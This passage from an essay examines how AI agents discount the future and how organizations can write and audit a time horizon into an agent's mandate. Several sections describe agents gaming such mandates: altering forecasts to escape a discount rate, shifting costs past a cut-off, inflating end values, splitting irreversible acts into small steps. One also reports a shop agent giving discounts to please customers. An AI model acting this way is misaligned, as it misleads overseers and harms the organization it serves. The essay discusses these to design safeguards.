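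Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later extended it to a full simulated year and to competing agents. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder version built from the sales records of a real vending company. One agent runs 20 machines in factories, offices and other places for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Deliveries take three days, stock expires, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The final score values unsold stock at cost, which makes it a better target than cash alone in one respect, because an agent has no reason to run its shelves down as the end approaches.

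The researchers compared five models with a program that follows textbook rules for managing stock:

| | Final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

Every run made money, a clear improvement on 2025, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in all three of its attempts. The weaker results could in principle come from impatience.

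Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days, though it often had the right products in the warehouse, already paid for, and needed only to spend 35 yuan on a visit. Ordinary impatience can't explain leaving those products there, because even a discount rate of 100% a year takes only about 0.2% a day off the value of later sales. Caring too little about next week's sales might explain empty machines if the agent still had to buy the stock.

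Kimi K3 made the reverse mistake in one run. It ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although it had 2,158 unsold units of one of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to a campus machine that had earned about 5 yuan in gross profit since the day before, and added four items. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than it had, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later. These are faults of forecasting, checking and memory. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations and did not count how often each kind of fault occurred, so part of the shortfall may still have other causes.

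Nobody can tell from Kimi K3's stockpile whether the model would have discounted the future at 4% or 11%, because it didn't compare costs with later benefits well enough for the rate to matter.

### A real shop and a simulated car company

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, passed up a customer's offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were colleagues entitled to the staff discount, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

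Impatience explains little of this. A shopkeeper who cared only about today would have taken the $100 and refused the discounts. The agent seems to have been too eager to please whoever it was talking to, and it did not stick to its own decisions. In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so it is unclear which helped more, but neither change was an instruction to be patient.

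Of these cases, a 2024 simulation comes closest to real short-termism. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, who are connected with the University of Cambridge, had GPT-4o act as chief executive of a simulated car company and compared it with 344 people, including students and bank executives. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* that GPT-4o beat the best people on most measures, such as product design and cost control. But after shocks such as a pandemic-like collapse in demand, the simulated board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the best students.

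The researchers described GPT-4o as locked into short-term optimization. The best students had avoided large commitments, which left them room to adjust, while the top executives made the same mistake as the model. But even a perfectly patient agent would have pursued growth if it expected no collapse, because growth would have seemed the best route to later profit. To distinguish impatience from a failure to expect the collapse, the researchers would have had to tell GPT-4o how likely one was. If it still made large commitments, it would have been undervaluing the future and not just misjudging it. GPT-4o is long out of date, and the result is mainly useful as an example of this ambiguity.

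### Whether to rely on the default

An organization should not rely on an unset default, even with a leading model. Most of the rates that Fish and colleagues measured would be sensible for a company or a ministry, but the organization did not choose them, and they can change without notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers implied a rate of 5.4%, and those of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, implied 11.3%. The present value of the plant's 2 million loss is about 1.2 million at the first rate and about 0.7 million at the second. After a routine software update, the agent could therefore cancel the repair even though the company's own time preference had not changed.

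The default also depends on how the question is asked. The same kind of model can look more patient than people on a questionnaire and less patient when the amounts change. Choices about $100 may be a poor guide to how an agent treats a maintenance budget. Agents in real work also face other pressures, such as the manager's bonus that led models to cut research spending in So and Imas's experiment.

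The second test that Fish and colleagues used, with the rate supplied, separates preference from competence for single choices. For an agent that acts over many steps, the plant repair could serve the same purpose, in several versions:

| Version of the task | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The 2 million loss will come next month instead of in ten years | An agent that declines the repair has a problem that isn't about time |
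| The loss comes in year ten, and the instructions give a rate of 5%, then 12% | An agent that can apply a discount rate approves the first and declines the second |
| The instructions give no rate, and the tester raises the loss until the agent approves | The switching point gives the agent's own rate: about 1.6 million for 5%, 3.1 million for 12% |
| The forecast of the loss is somewhere in the plant's files, not in the instructions | An agent that approves only when the instructions state the loss is weak at forecasting or finding information |
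| The decision comes up after a hundred days of other work | An agent that approves on the first day but not on the hundredth may have lost track of the plan |

The simulation would have to count losses in year ten, since an agent scored only on the first year would be right to decline. The tester should also run each version many times, reword it, and reverse the order of the options, because otherwise a model that picks whichever option is listed first could seem patient.

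The third version measures time preference only if the agent does well on the first two. If it does, and its discount rate is too high, telling it the right rate should be enough to correct it. If it fails the fourth or fifth version, a lower discount rate won't help, and the company would do better to give it an engineer's forecast or a reliable record of its past decisions.

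## How a time horizon can be written into an agent's mandate and checked

An organization that does not want to rely on a model's default time preference must write one into the agent's mandate. The obvious choice is a discount rate, since leading models apply a stated rate accurately. The mandate can also set a cut-off date, a value for the assets left at the end, a metric that predicts later results, or a limit on irreversible actions. An agent can obey any of these provisions and still defeat the provision's purpose, often without appearing to cheat.

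### A discount rate and a cut-off date

At 5%, the plant's 2 million loss in year ten is worth 1.23 million today, so an agent using that rate makes the 1 million repair. But the rate determines only how much the agent discounts for delay. At the same 5%, if the agent forecasts the loss for year fifteen, its present value falls to 962,000 and the agent declines the repair. It also declines if it keeps the loss in year ten but puts its chance at 80%, which lowers the expected present value to 982,000. An agent with a profit target would benefit from either forecast, so the forecast should come from someone who gains nothing by it, such as an engineer.

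A cut-off date is easier to check, but an agent can push costs past it. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2036, and a supplier offers a machine for 1 million payable in January 2027 or 2.5 million payable in January 2037. Paying later amounts to borrowing at 9.6% a year. The agent would still choose to pay later, because it doesn't count payments after the cut-off.

The board could instead use a rolling cut-off, always ten years ahead. Suppose a weak floor will cause a loss of 2 million in year twelve. Strengthening it costs 300,000 now, or 800,000 in two years, once a new production line stands on top of it. The agent ignores the floor today because the loss is more than ten years away. Two years later the loss falls within the cut-off, and the agent pays 800,000 to strengthen the floor instead of 300,000.

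### A value for what is left at the end

Both problems shrink if the agent's score includes what the plant is worth on the last day:

score = present value of cash flows up to year T + V / (1 + r)^T

where V is the value of the plant in year T. Suppose T is one year. An unrepaired plant then faces a 2 million loss in nine years, which lowers V by 1.29 million at 5%. Discounted for one more year, that is 1.23 million, the same figure as in the ten-year calculation. With an accurate V, an agent scored on a single year makes the repair.

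An accurate V is hard to get. Accountants usually write machines down by age, so a repaired machine and a neglected one of the same age can have the same book value, and the agent would then skip the repair. If the agent estimates the value itself, it can inflate the figure, as the simulated coffee roasters did when they held on to overpriced stock. An outside engineer's estimate is safer.

Universities with endowments have long faced a similar problem, since they must decide how much to spend now and how much to leave for later students. Tobin (1974), in *What is permanent endowment income?*, argued that trustees should treat the generations equally, which means having no pure time preference. They should spend only what the existing endowment could provide for ever, without counting on future gifts.

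Spending a fixed share of the endowment would follow this idea fairly closely, but a 20% fall in the market would then mean a 20% cut in spending. Many institutions therefore use a smoothed formula, which Mork, Harang and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm*, call the MIT-Tobin rule. The Yale Daily News described Yale's version:

spending = 0.8 × last year's spending + 0.2 × 5.25% × the endowment's value two years earlier

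In fiscal 2016 Yale spent about $1.2 billion, or 4.7% of the endowment's value a year earlier. To see what the smoothing does, take an endowment of 1,000 million that has been paying out 52.5 million a year. Its value falls to 800 million and stays there:

| Year after the fall | Spending with smoothing | Share of the endowment | Spending without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 million | 6.6% | 42 million |
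| 2 | 50.4 million | 6.3% | 42 million |
| 5 | 46.3 million | 5.8% | 42 million |
| 10 | 43.4 million | 5.4% | 42 million |

Smoothing lets the university spend an extra 52.5 million in total, a full year's budget at the old level. This spares teachers some unnecessary cuts if the market recovers, but leaves less money for later students if it doesn't. Another Yale Daily News article quotes the argument that smoothing also lets managers take more investment risk, because a bad year does less damage to the budget. Depending on the manager, that could be an advantage or a temptation to take too much risk.

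Norway applies a similar idea to a whole country. It saves its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global and, under a rule adopted in 2001, spends about as much each year as the fund is expected to earn after inflation. The expected return was 4% at first and has been 3% since the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund. That is about $64 billion from a $2.3 trillion fund, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026). The full 3% would have been roughly 675 billion kroner.

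The rule has kept a large fortune intact through several changes of government, which few written horizons can match, but it has not kept spending steady. In *Norway Selected Issues*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Vargas (2025) forecast that the budget deficit before oil money would reach about 13% of the mainland economy in 2025, nearly three times its 2010 level. Governments could spend more and still follow the rule because the fund had grown so much. A market crash would shrink the fund and might force sudden cuts. Norway could lower the percentage in good years and raise it in bad ones, but Vargas warns that frequent changes would make the rule less credible.

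A fund that spends its expected real return will almost surely end up with next to nothing, as Mork and colleagues explain, citing a 2021 result by Dybvig and Qin. Campbell, in *Investing and Spending*, a 2011 talk on university endowments, described that return as the amount an institution can spend without running down its endowment, but this is true only of the average outcome.

Suppose a fund gains 30% or loses 20% each year, with equal chances. Its expected return is 5%, so the trustees spend 5% of its opening value, and the fund grows by 25% or shrinks by 25%. A good year and a bad year together leave it with

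1.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375

of what it had. After fifty years the typical fund has shrunk to 20% of its original size, and after a hundred years to 4%. The average stays at 100% only because a few very lucky funds become enormous. The remedy is to base spending on the geometric return, the steady yearly rate that would produce the same growth as the actual ups and downs. Here it is about 2%, and spending slightly less than that would keep the typical fund at its original size. (These swings are larger than most real funds', so the decline is faster.)

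An agent in charge of such a fund could exploit the rule without breaking it, either by raising its own estimate of the expected return or by buying riskier assets with higher expected returns. Human managers may already do the latter. Mork and colleagues cite research by Campbell and Sigalov suggesting that large funds took more risk as safe interest rates fell, because they were allowed to spend what they expected to earn. Someone other than the agent should therefore set the expected return, and the mandate should limit the risk of a large loss as well as protect the average outcome.

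### A metric that predicts later results

Some effects take years to appear, but early signs may predict them. Google has made the best-documented attempt to find such signs and run a business on them. Showing more ads beside search results raises revenue at once, but users who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured this learning in *Focus on the Long-Term* and built a model to predict it.

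Companies usually test a change, such as different ads, by showing it to one group of users and comparing them with a group that sees the old version. Even after months, the two groups are still seeing different ads, so a difference in clicks could come from what users have learned or from the direct effect of the ads on the screen that day. The direct effect is usually larger, and it also shifts with the season and other changes to the system.

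*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to end the treatment, show both groups the same ads and compare their clicks. Any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience. But this method can't measure the effect until the treatment is over.

The other solution gives results while the test is still running. Google kept one group of browsers on the new version throughout. Each day it also picked a fresh group at random from a large pool that normally saw the old version, and showed it the new one for that day. Both groups saw the same kinds of ads that day, but only the first group was used to them. The difference in how often the two groups clicked showed how much users in the first group had learned so far.

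The researchers followed ten changes to how many ads Google showed and how it ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. It rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, meaning the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to.

A short test can miss a later loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, while users' clicking gradually falls by 8%, with half of that fall in the first two months. Revenue is still up 2.5% after one month, so an agent that judged the change then would keep it. But revenue drops below its original level during the third month and ends up 3.4% lower.

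Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It cut the number of ads on phones, where the effects were strong, by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited, but they give no revenue figure. The cut may not have lasted, since Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* describes a third ad appearing on some phone searches. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to the density of ads in LinkedIn's news feed.

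The Google model was built on very little data, because each data point required a study of about three months. It also predicted the effects of changes to the page layout poorly. Engineers who know this can avoid relying on the model for layouts, but an agent told to maximize the predicted long-term value would tend to drift towards whatever the model overrates, which would probably include some new layouts. The company therefore has to keep measuring the actual later results, on a group of users whose data the agent can't influence.

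A factory can use the same design. Suppose the plant agent wants to service its forty pumps less often and predicts from vibration readings that this will do no harm. The company could let it service twenty randomly chosen pumps less often for six months, then return all forty to the old schedule and compare the two groups' breakdowns over the next six months. If the twenty break down more often, the readings didn't show all the wear. Six months won't reveal damage that takes ten years to develop, so the test can't replace an engineer's forecast of the big repair.

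### Limits on acts that nobody can undo

Stopping an agent with a kill switch doesn't restore a machine it has already scrapped. Boards may therefore want to require approval for some irreversible acts, however good they look at the chosen discount rate. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gives an economic reason for this caution that holds even for boards that aren't risk-averse.

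Suppose the company owns a wetland beside the plant. Its agent can fill it in now for a warehouse, which would earn 20,000 in the first period and 100,000 in the second. An undisturbed wetland earns nothing in the first period. By the second, the company will know whether it protects the plant from floods. If it does, which is as likely as not, keeping it is worth 200,000, and otherwise 20,000. Leaving discounting aside, the choices are:

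| Plan | If the wetland prevents floods | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it now | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Never fill it | 200,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| Wait, then decide | 200,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

An agent that considered only two options, filling the wetland now or keeping it forever, would fill it. Waiting is better because the company can still build the warehouse later if the wetland turns out to be useless, but can't restore the wetland if it fills it and then learns it was valuable. The difference between 150,000 and 110,000 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the act can't be undone and there is a real prospect of learning more, which here depends on someone studying the floods.

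Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates this idea to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment. Their option value is the value of waiting minus the value of committing now, which in this example is 150,000 minus 120,000, or 30,000. An agent should use that figure to decide because it includes the warehouse income lost while waiting.

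The choice still depends on the discount rate. If the second period comes ten years after the first, waiting is better at any rate below about 9.6% a year. At 12%, the agent would fill the wetland now. A fixed limit on irreversible acts overrides that calculation, which is useful if the board doesn't trust the agent's forecasts. If the board does trust them, the limit means giving up returns it expects the organization to earn.

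The limit is also easy to get around. An agent forbidden to scrap a production line could sell its spare parts one at a time. Each sale would be small and each part replaceable, but eventually nobody could run the line. The agent could also cause irreversible harm by declining the plant repair. Once the machine fails, the company can no longer prevent the failure, even though declining looked cautious because it kept the 1 million and let the company decide later. The limit should therefore apply to related acts taken together, and should count letting a deadline pass as an act.

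### A specimen mandate

None of these instruments is enough alone, but a short mandate can combine them. One for the plant agent might read:

1. Discount the company's costs and benefits at 5% a year, after inflation. The board approved this rate on January 12, 2027. Allow for risk in the forecast and not in the rate.
2. Use the engineers' forecasts and count every effect in them, however late. Quarterly targets do not override this clause.
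3. For any project above 250,000, also report the result at 3% and 9%. Treat related pieces of work as one project.
4. If the three rates do not all give the same decision, ask the board's investment committee, and tell it the latest date for an answer.
5. Do not scrap equipment, sign a contract longer than two years or commit more than 2 million in a month without the committee's written approval. Ask before letting a repair or permit deadline pass.
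6. If a project would harm people outside the company, value the harm at 3% and report it separately, even if the company would not have to pay for it.
7. Only the board may change this mandate. The plant manager may reschedule an approved repair, but not past its latest date.
8. The board will review the mandate by January 12, 2028, and within a month of any change in the majority of directors. If it misses a review, keep the 5% rate but refer every project above 250,000.

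Under this mandate the agent would report the repair as follows:

| Discount rate | Present value of the avoided loss | Gain or loss from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,488,000 | +488,000 |
| 5% | 1,228,000 | +228,000 |
| 9% | 845,000 | −155,000 |

The pump repair is worthwhile at the board's own discount rate, but not at rates above about 7.2%. The agent has to ask the board because 7.2% lies between the two outer rates, which are the saving and borrowing rates from the earlier example of two owners. If the board had chosen outer rates of 3% and 7%, the agent would have gone ahead without asking. Setting the outer rates further apart makes the agent ask more often, and a board that sets them very far apart will spend its meetings on minor decisions such as pump repairs.

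Each of the five views gets something from the mandate, and none gets everything:

| Clause | View it serves | What its holders would still object to |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% rate, close to what owners could earn elsewhere | The owners' time preference should count | The rate stays the same for a year even if market rates move |
| Only the board may change the mandate | Whoever holds authority should decide | Reports at 3% and 9% reopen a question the board has settled |
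| Harm to outsiders valued at 3% | The public should decide, including future people | The board has to look at the figure but may still allow the harm |
| Results at 3% and 9%, with referral | Everyone's time preferences should count together | Patient and impatient owners get a hearing but no guaranteed weight |
| Limits on irreversible acts and monthly commitments | The agent should have a short horizon | The agent still plans decades ahead, and could prepare for a later result through small steps that need no approval |

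The public's objection is the most serious, because future neighbours cannot raise it themselves. A company could partly meet it by forbidding the worst harms outright. The owners' objection is easier to meet. For instance, the board could review the rate early if market rates move by more than a percentage point. People who want a short horizon would probably not accept the mandate for a much more capable agent, and could reasonably ask for approval of every step instead.

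In a ministry's version, clause 1 would name the official discount rate and the body that sets it, usually the finance ministry. The agent would refer close decisions to officials, and the review clause would follow the government's timetable for revising the rate.

### Checking that the agent follows it

The company should put the mandate in the agent's instructions, where the plant manager cannot edit it. Before the agent starts work, someone can test the referral clause with three versions of the repair. If the loss in year ten is 1.3 million, the repair fails at all three rates and the agent should decline it without asking. If the loss is 2.4 million, the repair passes at all three rates and the agent should go ahead. If the loss is 2 million, the agent should refer the repair. The agent has ignored the clause if it refers none of the three versions. Referring all of them is safe but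 not very useful.

Once the agent is running, an auditor can calculate the yearly return on each project it approved or refused. At a rate of 5%, a refused project returning 12% needs an explanation, as does an approved one returning 2%. There may be a good one, such as a shortage of engineers. The auditor should use the engineers' original forecasts, because the agent would most likely get around the rate by altering them.

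Postponed work needs a separate check. The agent can keep a list of every repair it has put off, with the latest date each can safely be done and the present value of the loss if nobody does it. If profit meets its target each quarter while the total loss on the list keeps rising, the agent is meeting the target at the expense of later years. Because of the plant manager's bonus, the auditor should take the list directly to the board.
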